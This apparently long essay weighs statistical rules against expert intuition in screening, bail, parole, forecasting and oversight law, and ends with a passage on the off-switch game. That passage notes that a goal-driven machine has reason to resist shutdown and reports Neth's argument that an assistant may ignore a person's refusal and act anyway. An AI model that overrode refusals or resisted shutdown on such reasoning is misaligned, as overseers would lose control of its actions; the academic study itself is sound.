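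Radiologists with AI caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% under the standard method (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. The remaining cancers were found between screenings, at rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 women against 93 (HealthDay, *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate*, 2026). That difference could easily be due to chance, though the trial was designed only to show that the AI method was no worse.

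Going by these figures, screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without. If the 80 or so extra cancers had been about to cause symptoms, the number appearing between screenings should have fallen by far more than 11. Most would probably have stayed hidden until at least the next screening. Finding them early may save some women's lives, but others may have had tumors that would never have harmed them.

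The trial shows that a health service can reduce the amount of reading radiologists do, without giving up their judgment, and still find at least as many cancers. It compared two screening designs, and radiologists read the images in both, so it can't show whether radiologists or the AI read mammograms better. It also can't separate the effect of sorting the mammograms from the effect of showing radiologists where to look.

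### When to ask for a judgment and when to let the person decide

A person's judgment can serve as an input when the same kind of decision comes up often, the person can give a rating before anyone has to act, and the organization can later check the ratings against outcomes. Parole, hiring and most hospital admissions meet these conditions. A bail court could ask its judges to rate each defendant before they see the algorithm's recommendation. These ratings might capture whatever the most skilled judges were seeing in the reports.

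The ratings may change once they affect decisions. A warden who wants a particular prisoner released has a reason to give the highest score, and a doctor who no longer makes the decision may examine patients less carefully. An organization can partly guard against exaggeration by looking at each rater's record, but a warden who rates a few dozen prisoners a year will take a long time to build one. The organization should therefore keep checking the ratings after it starts to use them.

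Some judgments don't come in a form that a rule can use. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, points out that Meehl's result applies to problems with a small set of possible outcomes and machine-readable data. Hayek's manager with the idle machine has a different kind of problem, because the useful knowledge is that a certain option exists, and nobody can rate an option that the rule's designers never thought of.

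Algorithms can use more tacit knowledge as they get better at reading text. Alur, Raghavan and Shah extend their result to free text, such as a doctor's notes, as long as some algorithm can turn the text into a reasonably well-calibrated prediction. A doctor who writes that a patient "looks gray and keeps asking for his wife" then doesn't have to turn the remark into a number. But the organization needs enough past notes with known outcomes to learn what such remarks predict, and a remark that appears once in ten years will be as hard to weigh as the broken leg in Meehl's example.

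Other knowledge is available only while the person is acting. Polanyi's cyclist can't report the right angle for the handlebars, and has to adjust them before anyone could ask. A surgeon who feels unexpected resistance has to stop cutting at once. A nurse who sees a patient turn blue should respond immediately, without stopping to fill in a five-point rating scale. In cases like these the person has to decide, even if a formula would have given a better answer from the same information, because nobody can enter the information into the formula in time.

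However, lack of time is a valid excuse in fewer cases than it seems. The emergency room doctors who admitted patients with internal bleeding could easily have recorded a rating while they waited for the blood tests that the score needed. The Pennsylvania parole interviewers wrote down their ratings before the board decided, but those ratings predicted almost nothing.

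## Under what conditions is expert intuition reliable?

The best evidence in defense of intuition comes from *naturalistic decision making*, a field whose researchers study experts in their normal work and are often impressed by them. In 1985 the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues helped start the field by interviewing 26 fire officers, who averaged 23 years' experience, about decisions they had made at fires. Fire officers, like surgeons, often have to act before anyone could put the facts into a formula.

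### Fire commanders and nurses

In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) asked each fire officer to describe a difficult or unusual incident from beginning to end. The interviewers then went through it again with a timeline, asking what the officer had noticed at each point and why he had acted as he did. They identified 156 decision points, moments when the officer could have acted in more than one way. Few officers saw these moments as decisions. The first fire chief Klein interviewed began by saying, "I don't make decisions," according to ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*.

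At 127 of the 156 decision points, the officer recognized a familiar kind of situation and took the usual action without considering others. At 18 he compared options, and at 11 he had to invent one. Most of the decisions took less than a minute. Klein concluded that experienced officers start with the first plausible option that comes to mind, imagine carrying it out, and change it only if they foresee a problem.

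In one case, an officer led a crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire. The water had less effect than he expected, and he noticed that the house was very hot and very quiet. He didn't know why, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The source was in the basement. The officer credited a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues think he had noticed that the heat, the sound and the effect of the water didn't fit together as they normally do.

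Fire officers' ability to recognize what to do seems to depend on having seen similar fires before. One fire, at an oil pumping station, burned for about a week, and the local officers had never dealt with anything like it. They recognized what to do at only 10 of its 22 decision points, compared with 117 of 134 elsewhere, and eventually brought in consultants.

The interviews show how experienced officers decide, but not how often they are right. Klein and colleagues did not study whether the decisions were correct, though they noticed errors in some. Nobody compared the officers with novices or with a rule. The officer who left the burning house may also have felt uneasy at fires where nothing happened, and would have had little reason to mention them.

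Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter conducted similar interviews with nurses in newborn intensive care. Some nurses could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first they couldn't explain how. By asking in detail about particular babies, the researchers identified a set of warning signs, some of which were not yet in the medical or nursing literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which became the basis of a training program for new nurses.

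The nurses had tacit knowledge about something important. They had difficulty explaining it at first, but the interviewers put much of it into words, so the initial difficulty did not prove that the knowledge could never be written down.

Remembered cases also leave out false alarms. Suppose a nurse feels uneasy about 60 babies in 1,000, and 15 of them are becoming ill. She is wrong three times in four, but a hospital should still listen to her, because a blood test does little harm compared with a missed infection. Another nurse might feel uneasy about 300 babies and catch the same 15, and her stories about those 15 could be just as impressive.

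### Where Kahneman and Klein agreed

As a young man in the Israeli army, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about each new candidate. He called this the *illusion of validity*.

Kahneman and Klein spent several years working through their differences, and found that they agreed about most of them. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), accept Herbert Simon's view that intuition is a form of recognition. Something in the situation reminds the expert of a pattern stored in memory, and the memory supplies the answer. Skilled intuition therefore requires two things:

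- The environment must contain cues that are reliably related to what the person is trying to predict or achieve. Kahneman and Klein call such an environment *high-validity*.
- The person must have had a chance to learn those cues, through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

A burning building probably gives some sign before it collapses, and a commander who has been to hundreds of fires has had the chance to learn it. Public information is unlikely to give a reliable sign of a stock's future price, because traders would already have acted on any such sign and changed the price. People can still develop skill when outcomes depend partly on chance. A good poker player loses many hands but learns to recognize favorable bets.

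Both conditions are necessary. The judges in Goldberg's practice study had plenty of prompt feedback, but the profiles predicted the diagnosis only modestly well, and none of the judges became as accurate as the rule.

People can also meet both conditions for one part of their job and not for another. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise* and think it is the norm. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid bills and poor at spotting fraud. A psychotherapist gets quick feedback on whether a remark upset a patient, but little on how the patient is doing five years later. Success at judging immediate reactions can make the therapist overconfident about predicting long-term outcomes.

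Skill can depend even on the familiar context of a task. In *A Sharp Test of the Portability of Expertise*, Green, Rao and Rothschild (2016) gave experts a task with the same logical structure as one they were good at, but without the familiar context, and their performance fell sharply.

Kahneman and Klein advise people not to rely on an expert's confidence, including their own, because a correct intuition feels the same as a mistaken one. They recommend considering instead how predictable the environment is and how much chance the expert has had to learn it. A warden who has known a prisoner for ten years may be an excellent judge of how he will behave in prison next month, but has had much less chance to learn how prisoners behave after release.

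### Does low validity explain why rules win?

According to Kahneman and Klein, the studies that began with Meehl show that people do worse than rules where the cues are weak, not that people are generally bad at judgment. Statistical analysis can find a weak relationship in a large set of records, and a formula can then apply it in every case, while a person may miss it or use it inconsistently. Kahneman and Klein know of no study in this tradition in which clinicians overlooked a very strong cue that the formula used. They think rules also do better than people in extremely predictable settings, such as airport trains, where people fail only because their attention lapses.

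This seems broadly right, but the lens model complicates it. A judge's inconsistency lowers accuracy by G × Re × (1 − Rs), where G is how well the judge's weighting of the cues matches the best weighting, Re is how predictable the outcome is, and Rs is how consistent the judge is. The loss therefore grows as the outcome becomes more predictable. With a G of .9 and an Rs of .75, it is .09 when Re is .4 and .18 when Re is .8. So if experts match the formula in predictable environments, they must be more consistent there or see something the formula leaves out.

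In the studies Karelaia and Hogarth collected, models beat the judges even though the cues predicted outcomes well, so weak cues can't fully explain the advantage of rules. But most of those judges were novices, without the long practice that Kahneman and Klein require for reliable intuition.

### Kind and wicked learning environments

Experience can also teach people the wrong lesson. The psychologist Robin Hogarth told the story of an early twentieth-century doctor in New York who was famous for detecting typhoid before its symptoms appeared. The doctor felt each patient's tongue before making the diagnosis. His diagnoses nearly always proved correct because he did not wash his hands between patients and was giving them typhoid.

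Hogarth called a learning environment *wicked* when its feedback is missing or misleading, and *kind* when its feedback is plentiful and accurate. In *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (2015), Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer make the distinction more precise by comparing the cases a person learns from with the cases the person later has to judge. The environment is kind if the two sets of cases differ only randomly, and wicked if they differ systematically.

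They give the example of a manager who hires people by test score and so never sees how those with low scores would have performed. If the people hired also get excellent mentors, their success will make the test look better than it is. If the local university lowers its standards without the manager noticing, past experience will be a poor guide to the new applicants.

Parole boards and bail judges learn in much the same conditions, because the selective labels problem affects their own learning as well as research on them. If a board releases an arsonist who sets another fire, it may refuse parole to every arsonist afterwards and never learn whether that was too strict. Hogarth and colleagues describe a similar pattern in managers who abandon a new process after one bad result.

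A formula fitted to the same records has the same gaps. A board member who relies on memory can hardly correct for them, but a statistician can know what is missing and try to adjust for it, for example by using the records of more lenient judges.

Judgment can be inaccurate even in a kind environment. Hogarth and colleagues count an environment as kind even when outcomes vary a great deal at random, and in that case nobody can predict them well. Accurate judgment requires predictable outcomes as well as experience that teaches the right lessons. Organizations can improve the experience people learn from. When Hogarth and Emre Soyer let people watch a random process play out many times, those people gave fairly accurate answers to probability problems that people usually get wrong.

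### Weather forecasters and political experts

Weather forecasters come close to meeting both conditions. They predict the same things every day, and by the next day they know whether they were right. Stewart, Roebber and Bosart found in *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) that forecasts of temperature and precipitation were highly accurate and that the forecasters mostly agreed with each other. Accuracy depended much more on how predictable the task was than on who made the forecast. Kahneman and Klein add that forecasters do less well with hail.

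The forecasters beat a computer model then in use, but did only about as well as a linear regression. So even experts who learn under excellent conditions may not predict better than a simple formula. We can use the two conditions to judge whether intuition is likely to be good, but not whether it is better than the alternative.

Political forecasting is much harder. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. Tetlock began collecting experts' forecasts and checking them years later. The course notes *Expert Political judgment* report that the experts, who typically had a doctorate and 12 years' experience, barely did better than giving each of three possible outcomes an equal chance. Those with more experience did no better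 than the rest.

Tetlock's experts forecast better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates, so knowing something about politics helped, even if specialist knowledge added little to what a newspaper reader would know. Kahneman and Klein say that the experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term forecasts, but they go too far in concluding that the task is impossible. The experts also had little chance to learn from their mistakes, because a person who predicts the state of a country in ten years gets one result per decade.

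Tetlock later helped run forecasting tournaments that gave people better feedback. They estimated the probability that events would happen within months, and received a score for each estimate. The most accurate, known as *superforecasters*, kept doing well on new questions. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, stress this kind of repeated success, because anyone can be lucky over a few cases.

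The superforecasters' record is good evidence that short-term political events are partly predictable and that some people are skilled at predicting them. It is weaker evidence that intuition is reliable, because people in forecasting tournaments can look up past frequencies, argue with one another and revise their estimates. They still use clinical judgment, but often slowly and carefully.

### Simple strategies that suit their surroundings

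The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues defend intuition differently, arguing that people often rely on *heuristics*, simple strategies that ignore most of the available information but work well in suitable environments. For example, a person who is asked which of two foreign cities is larger may recognize only one name and choose that city. This usually works because people hear more about large cities, but it fails when the recognized name is a small town famous for a disaster.

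Another heuristic, *take-the-best*, uses one fact at a time. Suppose an employer has to choose between two applicants and knows whether each passed a work test, has done the job before and has a relevant qualification. The employer looks first at the most reliable fact, say the test. If only one applicant passed, that applicant gets the job. If both passed or both failed, the employer compares their experience and, if that is also tied, their qualifications.

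This gives the same choices as a weighted sum with weights of 4 for the test, 2 for experience and 1 for the qualification. If the applicants differ on the test, the one who did better on it is always chosen, because 4 is more than 2 plus 1. Take-the-best can therefore do well for the same reason as equal weights, when the facts tend to favor the same applicant. Hogarth and colleagues also list this redundancy among the things that successful heuristics exploit.

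In this respect Gigerenzer's argument supports Meehl's. Anyone who writes down take-the-best and always follows it is using a rule, and one that is easier to apply than most. The disagreement is about whether people choose suitable heuristics on their own and stick to them. When a computer tests take-the-best on past cases, it applies the rule the same way every time. Good results show that the strategy works, but an employer who uses it in their head may still do worse, because they may get tired or make an exception for a charming applicant.

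### Did researchers study the wrong experts?

In a review of earlier research, the psychologist James Shanteau listed professions in which studies had found real expertise, including livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, grain inspectors and insurance analysts. He also listed professions whose experienced members did poorly: stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists.

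Professions whose experts judge well tend to involve stable subject matter, repeated tasks and feedback, while those whose experts judge poorly mostly involve predicting what people will do. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, points out that decision researchers had mainly studied the poor performers, while psychologists interested in how experts think had mainly studied the good ones. Each group then drew general conclusions about experts from its own sample.

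The lists may exaggerate the contrast, because researchers who admire experts usually compare them with less experienced colleagues, while Meehl's followers compare them with a formula. A clinician can do better than a novice but worse than a formula, as Kahneman and Klein note, and so can a grain inspector.

Still, Shanteau's point limits how far the comparative studies apply. Kahneman and Klein give nine examples from Grove's review in which rules did much better than human judgment, and seven of them concern behavior, such as job turnover, suicide attempts and juvenile delinquency. Such results are weak evidence about whether a fire commander should trust a feeling that the floor is about to give way.

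We can still learn a good deal from this research about parole, bail, hiring and admissions, because researchers studied those decisions directly. The people making these decisions also get poor feedback in their everyday work, so it does not excuse their performance in the studies. Rules also succeeded for reasons other than poor feedback and the difficulty of predicting human behavior. The two other examples on Kahneman and Klein's list are medical: throat infections, for which a swab gives a prompt answer, and disorders of the digestive system.

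The conditions that make intuition reliable often suit a statistical rule as well. Kahneman and Klein say that building a rule requires, among other things, a body of similar cases and a measurable outcome, and people learn from the same things. Weather forecasting had both, so it produced good forecasters and a regression that matched them. The case for intuition is strongest when a person can learn from many cases but the cues are hard to record, or when there is no time to enter them. Both were true of the commander in the burning house.

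### Perception and forecasting in 2026

In 1989 Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl still credited people with an advantage in recognizing visual patterns and translating languages. That advantage has largely disappeared. Software now translates everyday text well, and an AI system can read chest X-rays more accurately than most of the radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. Radiologists can still notice things in an X-ray that a particular set of algorithms misses, but a program can now learn to recognize things that people find hard to describe, using labeled examples as medical students do.

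Forecasting has changed even faster. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions about future events. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), the superforecasters still led every model. By July 2026, several systems had scores statistically indistinguishable from theirs, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One system did better than the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets, which often concern unusual events.

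Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound, and the institute lists the problem among its own caveats.

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids it by giving people and AI systems the same questions at the same time. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still did better than every individual bot.

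Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, judges that AI now equals or beats the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. It is less clear how well AI does on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Conditional questions are closer to what a decision-maker needs to know, but they are harder to score because only one of the possible election results happens.

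The forecasters and the bots can both work from public information, so these contests mainly test how well each side finds and combines it. A bot that matches the world's best forecasters on elections still lacks the information a firefighter gets from being inside a burning house.

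## Does better prediction settle who should decide?

Before researchers can compare a person's predictions with a rule's, they have to choose a criterion, such as re-arrest within a year. But a decision also depends on which goals are worth pursuing, and a criterion usually covers only some of them.

Suppose a bail judge releases a mother who will probably miss her court date, because jailing her would put her children in foster care. A study that counts missed court dates will score the release as a mistake. Economists call this *omitted-payoff bias*. When a study leaves out something the judge cares about, a rule can do better than the judge on the measured outcome but worse on aims that nobody recorded.

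Kleinberg and colleagues considered this problem in their study of New York bail, since judges might care about racial inequities, or about violent crime more than other crime. They used the records to check both possibilities. In their simulations, the algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also lowering the percentage of Black and Hispanic people in jail, so neither aim explains why the judges did worse. The researchers could not check aims that the records don't cover, such as keeping a family together.

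Sentencing involves even more of these aims. Ludwig and Mullainathan point out in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (2021) that a sentence also depends on the defendant's remorse and on society's sense of what the crime deserves. No later event can show whether a judge was right about what a crime deserved, so better forecasts of reoffending can improve only part of the decision.

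Designers can also choose a criterion that is a poor substitute for what they want. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a recommender system that predicts what people will click on. Its designers hope to learn what people prefer, but people often click mindlessly.

Unrecorded aims don't always count in the judge's favor. A release or detention that looks like a mistake may have served an improper aim, such as winning the next election.

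### When the less accurate decider does less harm

Even with an agreed criterion, the number of mistakes may be a poor guide to the harm they do. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people come to an emergency room with chest pain, and 100 of them are having a heart attack. In the table, each needless admission counts as one point of harm and each missed heart attack as ten.

| | Heart attacks missed | Needless admissions | Correct decisions | Harm |
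|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 30 | 50 | 92% | 350 |
| Doctor | 10 | 150 | 84% | 250 |
| Same rule, lower cut-off | 10 | 120 | 87% | 220 |

The rule in the first row makes half as many mistakes as the doctor but does more harm. The doctor does less harm than the rule whenever a missed heart attack is more than five times as bad as a needless admission.

This doesn't show that the doctor should decide. In the last row, the same rule with a lower cut-off misses no more heart attacks than the doctor and admits fewer healthy people. When one kind of error is worse than the other, that is often a reason to move the cut-off, and it is a reason to let the person decide only if no cut-off does as well. Using a single cut-off also treats each kind of error as equally bad for every patient, though someone who cares for a disabled husband may dread a needless night in the hospital far more than someone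 who lives alone.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl in 1989, and Grove and his colleagues in 2000, noted that few studies had weighted errors by how much harm they did. Such studies still seem uncommon, partly because researchers would have to say, for example, how many needless days in jail are as bad as one crime.

The economist Ashesh Rambachan found a way to test judges without first deciding how bad a missed court date is compared with an unnecessary detention. Suppose a judge releases some defendants charged with theft, and 60% of them miss court. The records of more lenient judges suggest that only 20% of the people she jails on drug charges would have missed court if released. If she releases people whenever she thinks their risk is below some limit, the releases imply a limit of at least 60%, and the detentions imply one of at most 20%. No single limit fits both, even if she has private information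 about each defendant. Either she misjudges the risks, or she has some other reason to treat the two charges differently. Rambachan allows for the second possibility by letting the judge's limit vary with some recorded facts, such as the current charge or the defendant's age, and then looks for contradictions among defendants who share those facts.

A judge who fails this test is making mistakes by her own standards, but that doesn't settle who should replace her. Rambachan concedes in his paper that replacing judges entirely "has ambiguous effects that depend on the policy maker's objective," according to the Courthouse News article *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

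### When circumstances change

A rule can also predict well for years and then stop. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, studied a widely used program that warns staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When the pandemic arrived, the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, but daily alerts increased by 43%. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020.

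These figures count all alerts, and some of the additional ones may have been right, because Covid-19 can itself cause sepsis. But wards were suddenly full of patients with fevers from a new virus, and someone had to change a formula fitted to earlier patients before it could account for them.

Grove and Meehl reply that people who raise this objection apply a double standard. Clinicians also learned their habits from past cases, so a change in the world will make their predictions worse too. A formula that has lost accuracy may therefore still predict better than they do. Grove and Meehl recommend rechecking formulas from time to time, and strongly urge it after several years, though they knew of no general finding about how long a formula stays accurate.

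They also say that rechecking takes little professional time, because a trainee or a supervised clerk can count the hits and misses. If a rule's hit rate has fallen from 80% to 70%, a count of 200 cases will usually reveal it. But a clinic with 20 such cases a month would need ten months to collect that many, and the pandemic changed hospitals within weeks. Staff who see alerts going off for one patient in five can report the problem much sooner.

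Courts also face the selective labels problem. A court that jails everyone with a high score can't observe what they would have done if released, so it will never learn that the score has begun to overestimate their risk.

Still, a rule's faults are usually easier to find than a person's. Anyone with access to a rule can run it on invented cases, or change one fact and see the effect, while a judge may not know why she decided as she did. Kleinberg and colleagues, in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, add that with proper regulation the records would show every case in which a person overrode the algorithm. Ludwig and Mullainathan agree that algorithms are easier to diagnose and fix than people, but only if someone regulates them well. They think existing regulation gives the builders and buyers of criminal justice algorithms little incentive to build them carefully.

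Someone who notices that a rule has stopped working may well be relying on tacit knowledge. A nurse, for example, may feel that a program's alerts no longer fit her patients. The hospital can use her warning without letting her override the program for each patient, but it needs a way for her to report the problem and someone with the authority to switch the program off.

### Reasons that would survive perfect prediction

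If a rule predicted the criterion perfectly, no one could argue that a person on the spot should decide because their tacit knowledge lets them predict better. Several arguments for a human decider that don't depend on tacit knowledge would remain.

One reason better prediction doesn't settle who should decide is that people have authority over their own aims. Grove and Meehl imagine a patient whose doctor recommends an operation for a painful illness. The patient asks how often people die in surgery, and might accept a risk of one in a thousand but not of five in a hundred. The example shows, as Grove and Meehl intend, that patients should want statistics. But the patient still has to decide whether relief from the illness is worth the risk, and can refuse the operation without claiming to know the risk better than the surgeon does.

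Patients' authority over their own treatment rests partly on private knowledge, since they usually know better than anyone how much an illness bothers them and may struggle to put it into words. The same gap in knowledge matters for machines with incomplete information about what people want. Even if a rule could work out a patient's wishes exactly, though, most people would still object to surgery without the patient's consent.

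Officials' authority is different because they decide about other people on the public's behalf. In the Denver bullet case that Dawes describes, policymakers kept control of the aims, while experts supplied the ratings and a formula combined them. A legislature can similarly decide how much risk to accept from parolees without deciding each case. If it gives a parole board the job of weighing mercy or what a prisoner deserves, the board's authority doesn't depend on how well it forecasts.

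Another reason is the right to be heard. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, notes that people subject to automated decisions often get no notice of them and no meaningful chance to inspect or challenge them. A hearing can improve accuracy, for example when a prisoner points out that the file lists someone else's conviction. This benefit depends on the prisoner's private information, though hardly on tacit knowledge, and an official could correct the file and run the rule again. Even if a perfect rule made such corrections unnecessary, many people would still think the state owed Calvin Alexander, the Louisiana prisoner who lost his parole hearing, a chance to answer before it kept him in prison.

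Whether people feel fairly treated is a separate question, and the evidence on it is mixed. Green cites research in which people found decisions by algorithms less fair and less trustworthy than decisions by humans. But *Artificial fairness?*, an experiment on police decisions, found no overall difference in perceived fairness between an officer's decision and an algorithm's, though the effect of using an algorithm varied between the two scenarios participants read. Participants thought a decision fairer when it turned out well, whether an officer or an algorithm had made it. They were only reading about the decisions, so they had less at stake than the people such decisions affect.

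Accountability would matter even under a perfect rule, because someone has to answer for choosing its criterion and cut-off. But accountability is a weaker reason for having a person decide each case. Voters can hold a legislature or an agency head responsible for a rule, and may find that easier than tracing a pattern of bad decisions to dozens of separate judges.

### The ethical case for the better predictor

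Supporters of rules think that using them is the more ethical choice. Some clinicians object that using a formula means treating the patient as an object and spoils the personal relationship. Grove and Meehl answer that caring about someone means wanting what is good for that person, as Thomas Aquinas held. They argue that a clinician who knowingly uses a less accurate method because it feels warmer is using the patient for the clinician's emotional comfort, and they call the objection immoral "behind a moral mask". A doctor can still be kind to a patient when choosing a drug by its success rate.

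One reply to the objection that statistics can't apply to a unique individual is to imagine that a dictator forces you to play Russian roulette with one of two six-chamber revolvers. One holds five bullets and the other one. You would take the revolver with one bullet, even though you will never repeat the choice.

Dawes (2002), in *The Ethics of Using or Not Using Statistical Prediction Rules*, argues that if a well-validated rule predicts better than professionals in the relevant setting, psychologists should use it and take no part in the prediction themselves. He rejects even the compromise in which professionals use the rule to "educate" their intuition.

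Dawes and Meehl worry about the people harmed by worse predictions. In the earlier invented example, a parole board that overrode its rule was right about 65 prisoners in 100 instead of 70. Each of the five additional mistakes either keeps someone in prison for no good reason or leaves someone the victim of a crime that the rule would have prevented. Someone who defends the board because hearings are valuable should be willing to say that they are worth this harm.

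People using their discretion can also be unfair in ways that have little to do with forecasting. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a study in which Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6% longer after unexpected losses by the Louisiana State University football team. In another study, immigration judges were 7% less likely to rule for an applicant when it was 10 degrees hotter outside. A defendant can object to this treatment without knowing which sentence was right, so rules have an advantage in fairness that doesn't depend on their accuracy.

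These arguments are convincing where the only open question is what will happen. They don't show that the rule should make the decision. Dawes's conclusion concerns the prediction, and a psychologist who accepts the rule's estimate can still help a client decide what to do about it. The charge of using people for one's own comfort is also weaker when the patient asks for a doctor's judgment, knowing it is less accurate, and bears the risk alone. In parole or child welfare, other people bear much of the risk.

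### Laws that put a person in charge of the rule

Many governments have tried to avoid the choice by using algorithms but requiring a person to oversee them. Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on such oversight. Twenty restricted fully automated decisions, 14 emphasized human discretion, and 7 required human involvement to be "meaningful" without defining the term precisely. The European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal, has since become law.

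Green thinks these policies fail because people can't do what the policies require. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. People tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases and to follow automated advice that is wrong. This second habit, called *automation bias*, persists even after training. Explanations of how an algorithm works can also lead people to trust its mistakes.

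The evidence supports Green's doubts about oversight as a general safeguard, with some exceptions. Green notes that the Allegheny County screeners caught many errors, and a minority of the bail judges in the later study by Angelova and colleagues did better than the algorithm. Green also sees promise in asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's answer.

Green also argues that oversight makes it easier to adopt bad algorithms. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentences only if it changes some of them, so a court that accepts scores only when they change nothing has no reason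 to use them.

Oversight can also shift blame to the people with the least power. After Detroit police arrested a man because of an incorrect facial recognition match, the three companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed them too, although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The chief and the companies were responsible for buying and using the system, but the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Keeping a person in the process therefore doesn't guarantee accountability and may weaken it.

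Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they use it, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and then get public approval. This seems a sensible test of oversight meant as quality control. It is less suited to a hearing that exists because people have a right to be heard, since such a hearing could be worth keeping even if it didn't make decisions more accurate. An agency that defends a hearing on that ground should instead have to show that people learn the case against them and that the official who hears their answer can change the result.

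## What follows for a machine that must choose whether to defer?

Bail judges and child-welfare workers decide how far to follow a rule. A machine that acts on someone's behalf may face the reverse choice of whether to act on its own estimate or wait for a person to decide. Researchers have studied this choice mathematically, partly out of concern that a capable machine might prevent people from switching it off. A machine built to pursue a fixed goal has a reason to do that, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

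Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a machine that is supposed to do what is good for a person but is unsure what she wants. It is considering one action and has three options:

- It can act immediately, without giving her a chance to stop it.
- It can switch itself off, which has a value of 0.
- It can tell her what it proposes to do and wait. She then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

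*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's designers. Rob, a digital assistant, could book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob can tell, the booking is equally likely to have any value to her from −40 to +60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first and Alice answers correctly, she accepts 60% of the time, when the booking is worth 30 on average, and refuses the rest of the time, which is worth 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30, or 18, on average.

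### When the person never makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a machine never does worse by deferring to a person who always chooses correctly. The person allows a good action, which gives the same result as if the machine had acted at once, and stops a bad one, which gives the same result as if the machine had switched itself off. The machine therefore gets the better of the two results without having to determine whether the action is good. The researchers compare this to a theorem in decision theory that free information never makes a decision worse on average.

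The proof also holds when the machine is confident. Suppose the booking's value lies between −10 and +90, so Rob is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel. Asking is still worth slightly more than booking at once, 40.5 compared with 40.

A small rate of human error is enough to erase that half-point advantage. Neth calculates that Rob does better to book without asking if Alice gives the wrong answer more than about 1.2% of the time. The threshold is low because a mistaken refusal loses 45 on average, while a mistaken acceptance loses only 5, and Rob expects far more chances for mistaken refusals.

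Rob would still lose nothing by hearing Alice's answer if it were free to ignore it. With an error rate of 2%, a refusal would leave a chance of about 16% that she really wanted the hotel. Rob would book it anyway, because the possible gain is so much larger than the possible loss. Neth argues that a machine with good reason to listen to people may still lack a good reason to obey them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider people who make mistakes. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. If the machine's uncertainty about the action's value follows a bell curve, the average benefit of deferring over its next best option is

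σ² × r − |μ| × c

Here μ is the value the machine expects the action to have, and σ is the standard deviation of its estimate. The person's responsiveness, r, is how steeply her chance of approving rises with the action's true value, averaged over the values the machine considers possible. The last term, c, is the chance that she goes against the machine's best guess. If her objections were unrelated to the action's value, r would be zero and deferring could never help. Deferring is most useful when the machine is very unsure and her choices closely follow what is good for her.

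### A threshold for deferring

A simpler version of the game shows how it relates to the dispute between clinical and actuarial prediction. Suppose an action is good with probability p, and is worth +1 if it is good and −1 if it is bad. Doing nothing is worth 0. The person judges the action correctly with probability q, whether it is good or bad.

Acting without asking is worth p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. If the machine defers, it gains 1 when the action is good and the person approves it, which has probability pq. It loses 1 when the action is bad and she approves it by mistake, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − q). Deferring is therefore worth

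pq − (1 − p)(1 − q) = p + q − 1

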